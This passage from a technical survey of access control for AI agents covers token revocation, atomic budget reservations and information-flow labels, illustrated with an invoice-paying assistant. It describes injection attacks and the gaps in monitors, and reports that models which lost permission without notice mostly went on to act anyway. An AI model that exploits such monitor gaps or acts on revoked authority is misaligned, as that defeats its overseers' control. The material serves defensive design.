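Cryptography can guarantee that later holders don't widen a permission, but it can't guarantee that the first grant was sensible. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system called CAPMAS that combines macaroons with a step that selects each permission's scope by meaning. The survey notes that this kind of selection may depend on a model. If a model wrongly includes payments in the scope of a summarising task, every token in the chain can have a valid signature and still permit a payment.

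*Agent-ZTA* (2026) distinguishes the maximum authority a delegation allows from the part an agent may exercise now. Designers have to specify whether a problem with one agent, such as a compromised invoice reader whose token nobody has revoked, reduces what the extractor and other agents in the chain may do. An auditor can't assume it does merely because the system uses delegation chains.

### Ways to end a permission

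| Method | What ends the permission | What the gateway needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The time in the token passes | An accurate clock | An unwanted token works until then |
| Revocation list | Somebody adds the token's identifier | A current copy of the list | Copies can be out of date |
| Server-side handle | The server closes its own record | Access to that record at every use | Work stops if the server is down |
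| Closure | A trusted event ends the subtask | A reliable source of events, and a way to revoke | The event may come too early or never |

Expiry requires no communication, but shortening a token's lifetime to speed up revocation means renewing it more often. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* considers five-minute tokens that an agent must keep renewing. The issuer revokes authority by refusing the next renewal. An agent that works continuously for eight hours would renew its token 96 times, and a revocation could take up to five minutes to take effect. With 30-second tokens, the delay falls to at most 30 seconds, but the agent needs 960 renewals.

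A revocation list takes effect as soon as the gateway receives the new entry. The gateway has to fail closed here too, or an attacker could keep using a revoked token by blocking updates. Birgisson and colleagues also mention epoch counters, which revoke many tokens at once. Each token records the epoch in which it was issued, say 4. When an administrator raises the counter to 5, the gateway rejects all the old tokens. Macaroons can also carry a caveat that requires fresh proof from a separate revocation service with each request.

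A server-side handle is a reference to a record on the server. The holder can't learn or change anything by inspecting the handle, and it stops working once the server closes the record. Handles suit an agent whose calls already go through a gateway, since the gateway can keep the records.

Unlike the other methods, closure determines when a permission should end. Somebody has to connect the event to a mechanism that revokes the permission.

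### PORTICO and permissions that outlast their purpose

Agents often keep access for a whole task when they need it only for one part. To address this, *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) combines handles with closure in PORTICO, a monitor for coding agents.

In the main example, the agent has to add an optional timeout setting to `src/api.py` and carry it through to `src/serialization.py`. A written contract gives the agent access to the first file and its tests from the start, makes the second file available on request, and forbids access to a file of packaging notes.

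1. The agent tries to read the packaging notes, and PORTICO refuses.
2. The agent requests access to the second file. The contract allows this, so PORTICO creates handles for reading and writing it.
3. The agent uses the handles to read and edit the file.
4. The tests pass. PORTICO revokes the handles and removes them from the options it offers the agent.
5. The agent presents an old handle, and PORTICO refuses it.

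PORTICO accepts closure events only from trusted sources, such as tests it started itself, the software that manages the task, or an authenticated person. The model's statement that a subtask is complete has no effect. For the invoice assistant, a confirmation from the payment service could end its access to an order, but an email in which the supplier declares the matter closed could not.

To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that made the same grants at the same moments but never revoked them. Both completed the task in all ten runs without going outside its scope. When the agent tried to reread a file after closure, PORTICO blocked it in all ten runs, while the other version allowed it in all ten.

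The tests were very small, and Santos-Grueiro treats repeated runs as checks of reproducibility, not as independent samples. The result follows almost directly from the design, since a system that never revokes a handle will accept it later. A further audit tested six attempts to use an old handle for a forbidden write. PORTICO blocked all six, and the other version allowed all six. Similar sets of six covered file writes, version control changes and network requests. These tests show that revocation worked, but not how often a real agent would misuse an old permission.

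Closure also leaves some tasks unfinished. In a larger set of coding tasks, agents completed 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO, compared with 180 with a fixed list of allowed tools. In a supplementary test on real software projects, they completed 31 of 42 runs with PORTICO and all 42 with the version without revocation. Some permissions ended too early, and some agents didn't ask for new ones. The firm would probably accept this for payments, where the bookkeeper can easily approve another token, but might not for reading old invoices.

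PORTICO refuses expired options and also hides them from the agent to reduce wasted attempts. The evidence is mixed. In one set of 20 runs, hiding them reduced the number of blocked proposals from 84 to 67. In a smaller test, there were 48 blocked proposals with hiding and 39 without.

### Work that continues after revocation

Revoking a handle doesn't erase file contents already in the model's context. It may also not stop actions the agent has already started. Suppose the assistant schedules a payment for Friday, and the payment service checks the token only when it accepts the request on Wednesday. If the bookkeeper revokes the token on Thursday, the payment may still go out.

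*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists other ways work can continue after revocation, including through queued messages, reservations and credentials that the agent passed on earlier. Cancelling a task may only record a request to stop it. Ending the agent's process doesn't affect jobs on other machines.

Their solution first retires the original grant so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Every service that could still act then installs a fence, a check that runs when an action takes effect. The services also account for work they accepted before the fence, including messages in transit between them. If any service doesn't answer, the system reports the result as indeterminate instead of assuming that everything has stopped.

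Shutting down every agent that received the authority would be too crude, because a shared agent might be working for the bookkeeper and a sales manager under separate grants. If the bookkeeper withdraws one, the agent should be able to continue the sales manager's work, but only after the system has recorded that this work depends on the other grant.

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol without real outside services. In two runs that only cancelled the task and one that only retired the grant, an action scheduled earlier was still accepted. It was rejected in two runs that also installed a fence. For the invoice firm, this means the payment service must either check the token again on Friday or let the bookkeeper cancel scheduled payments.

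### The gap between check and use

Even an immediate payment leaves a short gap between checking the token and sending the money. The bookkeeper might revoke the token 10 milliseconds after the gateway checks it, and the payment service might send the money 10 milliseconds after that. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. PORTICO avoids it in its tests by handling requests one at a time. Santos-Grueiro warns that a system with concurrent requests must either put revocations and actions into a single order or check the handle again immediately before the action.

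The facts behind an approval can change too. The bookkeeper might correct the timber merchant's account number after the monitor has approved a payment to the old one. The token would still be genuine, unexpired and unused. Agents are especially prone to this problem because a model may take seconds or minutes to act on a record after reading it. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies a version in web browsers, where a page changes after the agent has chosen what to click, so the click does something else.

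These failures occur in real products. Santos-Grueiro's *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examined 17 security advisories from three agent products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In five, an approval remained in force after the facts it depended on had changed. In the other 12, the approval had never covered the action the system carried out.

The study also tested how five models behaved after losing permission. When notified in time, GPT, Fable and Sonnet models avoided nearly all unauthorised actions, while two others did less well. Without notice, all five mostly completed the task, even when they could have discovered the change by reading a record. The service that carries out the action therefore has to check permission itself. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the service uses up a single-use permission and performs the action in one indivisible step, so a revocation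 comes either before both or after both.

Another remedy is to combine the check and the action in one tool. *Mind the Gap* (2025) does this for pairs of calls that a language model has marked as risky, and also rewrites prompts and monitors for unsafe sequences. A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), reports that these methods together reduced the share of runs with such flaws from 12% to 8% on a benchmark of 66 tasks. Two-thirds of the flawed runs remained, so a firm shouldn't rely on a model to find every risky pair. The invoice firm could also prevent the use of an old account number by having the payment service look up the account itself.

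### Binding a token to an action and a state

When one tool can't do everything, the token can record what the approval depended on. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes a system that does this in three stages. It puts the proposed action into a standard form and estimates the possible loss. If the remaining budget covers that amount, the system reserves it and issues a token. It then checks that the token still matches before carrying out the action.

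The token contains three hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from data. The first covers the action, the second covers the records that the decision relied on, and the third covers a safer alternative to use if the action can't go ahead. For the timber merchant's payment, the first two might work like this:

```
action hash = hash(pay_invoice, timber merchant,
                   account on record, €480.00, order 131)
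state hash  = hash(timber merchant's account on record,
                   order 131: price €480.00, not yet paid)
```

If an attacker changes the recipient, the action hash no longer matches, and if the bookkeeper corrects the account on record or pays the order by hand, the state hash no longer matches. In either case, the system cancels the token and must evaluate the action again or take the safer alternative, such as asking a person. The token also records the maximum loss, an expiry time and the policy version, so a change of policy invalidates it.

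Identical facts must produce the same hash, so Chen's system sorts tables and columns, rounds decimal numbers to six places and converts times to a single format before hashing. Without these steps, a harmless change in row order would invalidate the token.

The firm also has to choose which records to include in the hash. Hashing the whole supplier list would cancel the timber merchant's payment whenever somebody corrected another supplier's phone number, while hashing only the order would miss a change to the account. A good guide is to include the records that the payment rule uses, because a change to any of them could change the decision.

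The system can still misinterpret an action whose hash matches. In one of Chen's tests, a tool that sent raw database commands carried a hidden instruction to delete a table. An early version of the system classified the command as an ordinary outside message and let it run, although that version would have blocked the same deletion through the normal tool. A stricter version examined the command itself and blocked it. Chen also says the design offers no protection if an attacker can create tokens or take over the program that carries out actions.

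The record can still change in the short time between the hash comparison and the payment. When the records and the action are in the same database, a transaction can cover both. The invoice firm's supplier list and payment service are separate systems, so the gateway should lock the timber merchant's record, compare the hash, send the payment and release the lock only when the service confirms that it has accepted or rejected the request.

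## Setting budgets and enforcing them under concurrency

A token bound to one payment can't keep the day's payments within €3,000. To enforce that limit, the monitor needs a running total of what the agents have used, and the total must stay correct when several agents draw on the budget at once.

### What each limit bounds

A budget is a list of limits, often called a vector, with one for each resource an agent can use up. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) gives examples such as 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services, 10 rounds of work and $5 in outside costs. An agent that has used amounts c₁, c₂ and so on is within budget only while each amount is at most the matching limit b₁, b₂ and so on. Exceeding any one limit is enough to stop the agent, however much remains of the others.

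| Limit | What it bounds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model tokens | The text that the model reads and writes | A short, cheap call that pays €900 |
| Tool calls | The number of requests to tools | The size of each request and its result |
| Elapsed time | How long a task can run | How much the agent does in that time |
| Computing cost | The bill from the model provider and other paid services | Payments to suppliers |
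| Payments | The money that leaves the firm's account | The cost of running the agent |

Limiting an agent's steps or turns is a poor substitute for limiting its spending. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) ran a retry loop on several agent frameworks that could limit steps or turns but not cost. With the most verbose model, spending reached 1,395% of the intended cap.

A budget also never authorises anything. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that controls agents' access to files, tools and outside services, and explicitly requires each operation to pass checks on permissions, task scope, and policy or human approval, as well as fit the budget. The €940 payment to the attacker's account is therefore forbidden even if the firm has spent nothing all day.

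### Recorded overruns

Ye and Tan describe a four-agent research system that an engineering team deployed in late 2025. Two of the agents got stuck in a loop, asking each other for clarification. The loop ran unnoticed for eleven days and produced a bill of $47,000. The system had no stop conditions, spending limits or live cost monitoring.

Khan looked for similar cases in the public GitHub issue trackers of 21 agent projects. Each project had at least 1,000 stars and either offered a budget setting or already had an issue about overspending. Khan searched for terms such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", and kept 110 of 167 candidate reports. Of these, 63 were confirmed incidents. Most of the others were gaps that maintainers had acknowledged or requests for budget features. A second person labelled the reports independently, and the two sets of labels agreed well, with a kappa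 of 0.84 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

A single user reported the largest loss, about $2,150. In another incident, a user of Anthropic's Claude Code spent $235 in four days.

The catalogue shows that overruns recur across independently built projects, but not how common they are, because Khan chose projects partly for having had them. It also omits closed products and incidents not reported publicly in English. As a partial check, Khan selected 20 projects by popularity alone and found relevant reports in 12, although only one person labelled that sample. Retry loops were the largest group in the main catalogue, with 27 of the 110 reports, but that ranking is less certain because the two raters agreed only moderately on causes (kappa 0.44).

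### Reserving, running and settling

The simplest way to enforce a limit is to add up usage after each call and stop the agent once the total exceeds the limit. By then, the call that exceeded it has already happened. For payments, the firm needs to set the money aside before making the call.

Agent libOS distinguishes a preflight check from a reservation. A preflight check rejects an operation that would exceed the remaining budget, but it doesn't set any of that budget aside, so another operation can use it a moment later. A reservation sets aside the most the operation could use. Agent libOS budgets limit calls, tokens, data and processor time rather than money, but the same procedure works for a €250 payment.

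1. The monitor identifies the exact action and runs the other checks.
2. In one database transaction, it confirms the agent's permission, reserves €250 and records that it is about to make the payment. Nothing has left the firm yet.
3. It rechecks any facts that may have changed and sends the payment.
4. It classifies the result as completed, failed or unknown.
5. It settles the account by replacing the reservation with the amount actually spent.

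The remaining budget is the cap minus what the agents have spent and reserved. The evidence about the tool call's outcome determines what happens to a reservation.

| Evidence | The €250 reservation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The payment service confirms the payment | Becomes €250 spent | None |
| The monitor can prove that it never sent the request | Released | The agent may try again |
| The payment service confirms that it rejected the payment | Released, because no money moved | Find out why |
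| No answer arrives | Charged in full | Look for a receipt before trying again |

The last row matters most. Suppose the firm has spent €2,700 when a €250 payment times out. The monitor assumes that the payment failed, releases the reservation and lets the assistant try again. If the first payment did go through and the retry also succeeds, the firm has paid the supplier twice and spent €3,200, while its own account shows €2,950.

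Zhang therefore assumes that a call may have taken effect even after a timeout, a missing reply or a crashed process. When Agent libOS has no better measurement, it charges the maximum to the budget, marks the outcome as unknown and never blindly repeats the call. It can determine the outcome later only if the developer has installed a procedure for doing so, such as asking the provider for a receipt. This means a payment that never happened may block €250 of the day's budget until the bookkeeper checks the bank statement. An idempotency key makes a retry safer, provided the payment service honours it.

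Settlement can also fail, for example if the database goes down just after the bank accepts the payment. The failure doesn't undo the payment, so Agent libOS keeps the reservation on record until recovery can deal with it.

### Three payments at once

The firm now runs three workers that process invoices in parallel. They have spent €2,700 of the €3,000 daily cap, and each worker proposes a payment of €250 to a different supplier. Any one of these payments would fit, bringing the total to €2,950.

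If the monitor reads the balance, makes the payment and only then records it, all three workers can read €2,700 before any of them has recorded anything. This is a race, a fault in which the result depends on the order in which simultaneous steps happen to run. The remedy is to make the check and the reservation atomic, which means that no other request can come between them:

```
in one indivisible step:
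    if spent + reserved + amount ≤ cap:
        reserved = reserved + amount
        ALLOW
    else:
        REFUSE
```

| Request | Check first, record later | Atomic reservation |
|---|---|---|
| First €250 | Reads €2,700 and passes | Raises the total to €2,950 and passes |
| Second €250 | Reads €2,700 and passes | Would raise the total to €3,200, so the monitor refuses |
| Third €250 | Reads €2,700 and passes | Would raise the total to €3,200, so the monitor refuses |
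| Total for the day | €3,450 | €2,950 |

The monitor could also prevent the race by locking the account until the bank replies, but then every worker would have to wait for every payment. With a reservation, it holds the lock only while it updates the total.

Which of the three payments goes through depends on which request arrives first. If one of the invoices is urgent, the firm has to prioritize it before the requests reach the monitor.

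Khan reproduced this race with model calls instead of payments. Three workers shared a cap of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a US cent, and each call cost 23 units. The faulty version checked the balance before the call and recorded the cost afterwards. The other versions reserved 31 units per call, either from a shared balance protected by a lock or from a separate balance for each worker.

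| Version | Cap | Calls allowed | Units spent | Trials over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check first, record later (Python) | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared balance with a lock (Python) | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Shared balance with a lock (Rust) | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate balances (Rust) | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate balances (Rust) | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

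The locked Rust version spent only one unit because Khan used a much shorter prompt for it. Khan also turned off the model's random sampling, which made the 30 trials nearly identical, so they show how the fault works but not how often it would occur in practice. The faulty version stays within the cap whenever the cap is at least 69, so a developer who tests with a large budget won't find the problem. A better test sends several requests at the same moment when the budget has room for only one.

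Khan's own software uses the ownership rules of the programming language Rust, which stop a program from copying a balance or spending it after giving it away. The compiler rejected all three attempts to write the faulty version under these rules. The lock in Python worked just as well, so the compiler helps by catching a programmer who forgets the lock. It protects a balance only within one running program, so several copies of a gateway would still need a shared balance.

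### A cap per supplier and a cap in total

The invoice firm needs Ray's daily cap for each recipient and a second rule for the total:

```
spent(k, w) + v ≤ c        recipient k, day w, new amount v
total(w)    + v ≤ C        all recipients together on day w
```

Here c is €1,000 and C is €3,000, and both running totals include reservations.

If the firm had only the first rule and 12 approved suppliers, it could pay out €12,000 in a day without breaking it. If it had only the second, mistaken payments to one supplier could use up the whole €3,000 and leave nothing for the others. Suppose the firm has already paid the paper merchant €700, the timber merchant €900 and other suppliers €1,100, a total of €2,700.

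| Proposed payment, each starting from €2,700 | Supplier's total | Day's total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| €250 to the paper merchant | €950 | €2,950 | Allow |
| €250 to the timber merchant | €1,150 | €2,950 | Refuse, over the supplier's cap |
| €350 to a supplier not yet paid today | €350 | €3,050 | Refuse, over the total cap |

The monitor has to reserve against both counters in the same step. If it reserved €350 for the supplier first and then found that the total was too high, it would have to undo the first reservation, and a crash before then would leave €350 of that supplier's allowance blocked.

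The approved list already stops an attacker from starting new counters with invented supplier names. Each payment should count against the day it was reserved, so one reserved at 23:59 and settled at 00:01 counts against the first day. Even then, a supplier could receive €1,000 just before midnight and another €1,000 just after. A rolling 24-hour limit would prevent that, but the monitor would have to store the time of every recent payment.

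### Dividing a budget among agents

When one agent delegates work to others, their combined use must stay within the original budget. Ye and Tan call this conservation. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) gives a numerical example in which a coordinator divides six limits among three workers.

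| Limit | Coordinator's budget | Worker A | Worker B | Worker C | Workers' sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds of work | 30 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| Calls | 100 | 50 | 15 | 35 | 100 |
| Tokens | 500,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 160,000 |
| Seconds | 300 | 120 | 30 | 60 | 210 |
| Retries | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Handoffs | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

No sum exceeds the coordinator's budget, so the division is valid. The rule also counts the coordinator's own use. The workers have all 30 rounds and all 100 calls, so the coordinator can't make any calls itself. Ye and Tan avoid this by holding back a reserve, typically 10–15%.

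The proof of conservation starts with the agents that delegate nothing, each of which stays within its own budget. An agent one level up has a budget at least as large as its own use plus the budgets it gave out, so its use and that of all the agents below it fit within its budget. The same argument applies at each level up to the top. A program can check the division of budgets in one pass over the plan, before any model runs.

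Even with that check, the system still needs to track spending as the agents work. Talluri and colleagues assume that each tool call has a fixed, known cost. If costs vary, the basic result covers only the expected total, and a single run may exceed it.

Elapsed time doesn't belong in this sum if the workers run in parallel. Workers A, B and C would finish in 120 seconds if they started together, not 210. Adding the seconds is right for workers that run one after another, but it rejects parallel plans that would finish on time. For example, three parallel workers that need 200 seconds each would fit within a 300-second limit, but their times add up to 600. It is better to give all the workers the same deadline as a clock time, such as 10:05:00. The deadline also applies to a worker that starts late, which could overrun the limit if it had its own 120-second allowance. Processor time does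 add up, because three processors running for 100 seconds use 300 seconds of paid computing.

A firm can divide a budget in advance or let the workers draw on a shared pool. Separate allowances need no lock between workers, but they can leave money that no worker can use. If the three invoice workers divided the remaining €300 equally, each would have €100 and the monitor would refuse all three payments of €250, although the €300 would cover one of them. The same thing happened in Khan's test with separate balances and a cap of 60. Agent libOS counts each agent's use against its own limits and those of the agent that created it, and so on up the chain.

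Ye and Tan combine the two approaches by returning unused allowances to a pool. With 100,000 tokens and 10% held in the pool as a reserve, three workers would get 30,000 each. If the first finished after using 18,000, its remaining 12,000 would bring the pool to 22,000, available to any worker that needed more.

Mistakes in this bookkeeping can increase the total allowance. Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, reports a bug in an early version of a library that deducts a child's allowance from its parent's. The library accepted negative amounts, so giving a child −50 calls from a budget of 100 would have left the parent with 150. The corrected version accepts only finite amounts of zero or more, and a child can't have an unlimited allowance if its parent has a limit. Another risk is that a restart resets the count of tool calls. *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (2026) includes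 a test that checks whether the count continues after a program pauses for human approval and resumes.

### What Agent Contracts achieved

Ye and Tan tested conservation with three agents that researched, analysed and reported on 50 topics. They found zero conservation violations, meaning that the agents' allowances never added up to more than the total budget. But one agent used 56,000 tokens against its own limit of 40,000 before the system stopped it.

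In another experiment, a pair of agents wrote and reviewed code for 70 programming problems. With limits, they used an average of 3,461 tokens per problem, 90% fewer than the 34,606 they used without limits. They solved 52.9% of the problems with limits and 60.0% without, a difference of five problems that could be due to chance.

None of the limited runs can have reached the token limit of 50,000 per problem, because their mean and variance are too small. The saving must therefore have come from halving the number of rounds allowed, prompting the agents about their remaining budget, or limiting model calls. The variance fell by a factor of about 525, which suggests that much of the benefit came from cutting off a few very long runs.

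### Reserving for a model call

The monitor can check the amount of a payment in advance, but the length of a model's answer is unknown until the model has written it. A system that only checks between calls will sometimes exceed its budget, as the agent with 56,000 tokens did. *GateTruth* (2026), which tests agents on chip design, checks tokens, time and tool calls this way and acknowledges that one long call can exceed the budget.

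To stay within a money cap, the monitor has to reserve enough for the longest answer the request allows. Suppose a prompt contains 8,000 tokens at $3 per million, and the request limits the answer to 2,000 tokens at $15 per million. The monitor reserves $0.024 for the prompt and $0.030 for the answer, for a total of $0.054. If the answer is only 300 tokens long, the call costs $0.0285 and the monitor releases the remaining $0.0255. Sikaroudi's library also lowers the answer limit to the number of tokens left in the budget.

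Estimating the prompt's length adds a further margin. Khan's default method bases its estimate on the request's size in bytes, and it reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, with a median of 2.5. A method that adjusts to earlier calls lowered the median to 2.1. Counting the tokens exactly lowered it to close to 1 but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

Large reservations leave part of the budget unused. In one of Khan's tests, an agent had 40 tasks and a cap of $0.05. The system completed 22 of them for $0.0404 and refused the other 18. The average call had cost less than $0.002, so the remaining $0.0096 would have paid for about five more. But the system reserved about 5.6 times the actual cost for each call, or roughly $0.010, which was more than the remaining budget.

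The cost of reasoning models is harder to limit because they generate hidden text that the provider still charges for. Khan reports that this text can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer, and that the ordinary output limit doesn't cover it. The firm should set the provider's limit on reasoning and include it in the reservation. At $15 per million tokens, a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens adds about 1.5 cents per call.

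Settlement also relies on the provider to report usage correctly. Khan simulated 1,000 sessions in which the provider reported only half of the true cost. Spending exceeded the cap in 666 of them, the average overshoot across all 1,000 was 14%, and the software detected nothing. When the provider reported only a fifth of the cost, spending exceeded the cap in every session, by an average of 138%. Comparing the account with the actual bill every three calls reduced that average to 23%. Most firms can't get bills that often, but even a daily comparison would show that the reports were wrong.

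### Choosing limits from normal work

The firm can start from its logs when setting limits on tokens, calls, time and computing cost. It should record a few weeks of ordinary work without strictly enforcing limits, separate the records by type of task, and find the highest normal use of each resource. It can then set each limit somewhat above that level and count how many past tasks the limit would have stopped.

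The logs need to include long tasks. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that run up an agent's bill. The most expensive of the nine normal sessions with recorded prices cost $0.025, and the most expensive attack cost $3.404. A cap of $0.10 falls between the two, but when the researchers tried it on 24 longer workflows, it interrupted nine of them, each with nine of its ten milestones complete. A limit on consecutive tool steps did worse, stopping all 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps at the sixth turn.

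A second version of the money cap released up to $0.16 as trusted software confirmed that the agent was making progress. It completed 22 of the 24 workflows, compared with 13 under the fixed cap. Zhang and colleagues caution that the higher maximum alone could explain the improvement.

Long tasks also use more tokens than their number of steps suggests, because the agent loop sends earlier tool results back to the model with every call. If the first prompt has P tokens and each tool result adds T, then N calls read this many tokens in total:

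```
N × P  +  N × (N − 1) / 2 × T
```

With P = 2,000 and T = 1,000, ten calls read 65,000 tokens and twenty calls read 230,000. A firm that doubles the call limit for a difficult task must therefore more than triple the token limit.

Once the limits are in force, the logs show which ones need changing.

| What the logs show | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Legitimate tasks stop at the same step, or just before they finish | The limit is too tight for that type of task |
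| The monitor refuses work, but final spending stays well below the cap | Reservations are too large |
| The bookkeeper keeps raising a cap or paying invoices by hand | The cap is too tight |
| The largest normal task uses a tiny fraction of the limit | The limit is too loose to stop a runaway early |
| The first sign of a runaway is the provider's bill | The limit is too loose, or nothing enforces it |

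Warnings before the limit give people time to react. *SPOQ* (2026), a system for coordinating coding agents, recommends warning at 80% of the budget, slowing work at 90% and halting at 100%. One of its agents had used about $15 in tokens before anyone noticed. With the invoice firm's total cap of €3,000, the warning would come at €2,400 and the slowdown at €2,700. The slowdown would make collisions rarer, but the monitor would still need atomic reservations to prevent them entirely.

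Payment caps should be based on what the firm can afford to lose, not on the usual payments in its logs. If the paper merchant's invoices exceed €1,000 on two days in a quarter, the firm can leave the cap alone and have the bookkeeper pay those invoices by hand. The possible loss also depends on how long a problem can go unnoticed. A cap of €3,000 a day allows €15,000 in a working week, so a bookkeeper who reviews payments only on Fridays should add a weekly cap.

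## Labelling data and tracking untrusted influence

A budget limits how much an attacker can take, but it can't distinguish an account number that the bookkeeper entered from one that arrived in an email. The firm's payment rule can, because it compares the account with the supplier's record. Many actions have no such record. If the assistant also answers emails, for example, the firm can't list in advance every sentence the assistant may send to each supplier. For those actions, the monitor has to track where data came from and who may receive it.

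### Denning's lattice

Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) set out the standard way to label data and track its influence. Most systems of the time controlled which files a program could open, but not where the contents went afterwards. Denning's model gives every piece of data a security class. One rule determines which classes may flow into which others, and another determines the class of anything computed from several inputs.

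The combined class has to be at least as strict as the class of each input. Denning shows why with the statement `c := a + b`. A program allowed to run this statement but not to copy `a` into `c` could set `b` to zero and copy `a` anyway. The combined class should also be no stricter than necessary, or the rules would forbid harmless flows. Classes with these properties form a lattice, which means roughly that for any two classes, exactly one combined class meets both requirements.

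This structure lets a monitor check one step at a time, because if every step obeys the flow rule, the whole sequence does too. So a program can't get around the rule by passing data through a chain of intermediate files.

### A label with readers and a trust level

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, apply the model to agents. Their label has two parts, the set of people who may read the data and a trust level. To combine two labels, the monitor intersects the sets of readers and takes the lower trust level. Suppose the assistant reads the firm's confidential ledger and an email from the paper merchant, then writes a note based on both:

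```
ledger          readers {bookkeeper, owner, accountant}       trusted
email           readers {bookkeeper, owner, paper merchant}   untrusted
note from both  readers {bookkeeper, owner}                   untrusted
```

Only people who may read both sources may read the note. It is untrusted because whoever wrote the email may have influenced it.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that can enforce two rules on such labels. The first allows data to be sent only if every recipient is in its set of readers. The second allows a call with serious consequences only if both the call and its arguments are trusted. The assistant could therefore show the note to the owner, but it couldn't email it to the paper merchant or take an account number from the note. The first rule alone doesn't stop an injection,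 but it limits where the attacker can send data.

The firm can also use labels to keep each of its two paper merchants from seeing the other's prices. Each quote's label allows only the firm's staff and the merchant who sent it to read it. Only the staff may read anything based on both quotes, so the assistant can't send it to either merchant.

Combining labels can remove readers and lower trust, but never the reverse. After a long session, the assistant may hold data that it can't send to anyone outside the firm or use for any payment. CaMeL, FIDES and APPA all have ways to prevent this or recover from it, mostly by keeping untrusted text away from the main agent.

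### Why a language model breaks taint tracking

Taint tracking means following labels on data as a program runs. In ordinary software, each instruction has known inputs. If a line of code adds two variables, the result takes the labels of both, and every other variable keeps its own. A language model has no such line-by-line instructions to track, and *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) points out that any token in the prompt may influence any token in the output.

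*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, describes tracking labels through a model as an open problem. For now, a cautious tracker has to give the model's output the labels of all its inputs. Before long, every piece of data carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish one piece from another.

Searching for copied text doesn't solve the problem, because a model can reword a passage and keep its meaning. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) gives an example in three steps:

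1. "Fixed critical bug in Project Titan authentication"
2. "Resolved authentication issue in flagship project"
3. "Improved login security"

If a confidentiality agreement covers Project Titan, a tracker that searches for the project's name loses the label when text refers to the project without naming it. In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) search for protected values in their original form and several encoded forms, but acknowledge that this misses paraphrases, translations and values split into pieces.

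Labels also have to outlast the session. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test case in which an agent saves a confidential financial forecast to its memory, and three days later a new session copies the forecast into a report. A tracker that discarded its labels after the first session would not detect a problem in the second. The command shell for agents described in *Flowsh* (2026) avoids this by storing each file's label alongside the file.

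### Tainting everything after an untrusted read

The cautious approach is to let labels spread. In the basic version of FIDES, the model's output takes the combined label of the whole conversation. Arbiter-K, described in *From Craft to Kernel* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), goes further and taints everything the model produces, whatever it has read. Anything derived from that output is also tainted, and sensitive tools reject tainted arguments until a fixed check or a person has verified them.

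If the original labels are right and all data passes through the tracker, this approach misses very little. But it blocks a lot, including any unverified payment once the invoice assistant has opened a supplier's email. Flowsh has the same problem on a smaller scale. If a command reads a web page and the supplier list, every file it writes gets both labels, even a file that uses only the list.

In tests on the agent framework OpenClaw, Arbiter-K raised the share of dangerous operations blocked from 6.2% to 93.0%, while the share of harmless operations allowed fell from 93.0% to 88.8%. One layer of Arbiter-K's rules blocked 93.0% of the dangerous operations by itself, so these figures don't show how much the taint tracking contributed.

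### Labelling individual arguments

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to the boss. The page should determine the body of the email but not the recipient. A rule that can only allow or block the whole call must either block this legitimate email or let the page determine the recipient too.

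Their monitor, PACT, gives each argument a role, such as target, command, credential or content, and each role has its own trust requirement. Text from a web page can fill a content argument but not a target. When the agent combines several values, the result keeps all their sources and takes the lowest trust level among them. Fan and colleagues describe FIDES as judging whole calls, but the FIDES paper by Costa and colleagues gives an example in which the recipient must be trusted and the message need not be.

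PACT made no mistakes on a set of diagnostic tests when it was given perfect labels. On 20 real MCP tools, its automatic labelling assigned the correct role to 87.1% of arguments and the correct source to 77.4%. On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded against the three strongest models, but they completed only 38% to 46% of their tasks. PACT chooses the stricter label when it is unsure, which probably explains some of the unfinished tasks.

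PACT also doesn't check what a permitted argument contains. If the web page includes a link to a fake login page, the agent can copy the link into the body of the email, because content is allowed to come from the web.

### Checking where sensitive arguments come from

A monitor can also leave the model's output unlabelled and examine only the finished call. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's AGENTCAP does this for the arguments that a policy lists as sensitive. The sample banking policy has one such entry:

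```
bound_params: [recipient]
```

The policy's author marks the user's task as trusted, along with selected fields that the application controls. Free text that the agent retrieves, such as the body of an email, is untrusted. As the agent works, AGENTCAP records the values that each source contains. When the agent proposes a payment, AGENTCAP checks those records and refuses the call unless the recipient appears in a trusted source.

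For the invoice assistant, the firm would list the account number as a sensitive argument and mark the supplier list as trusted.

| Account number in the proposed payment | On the supplier list | In an email | Decision |
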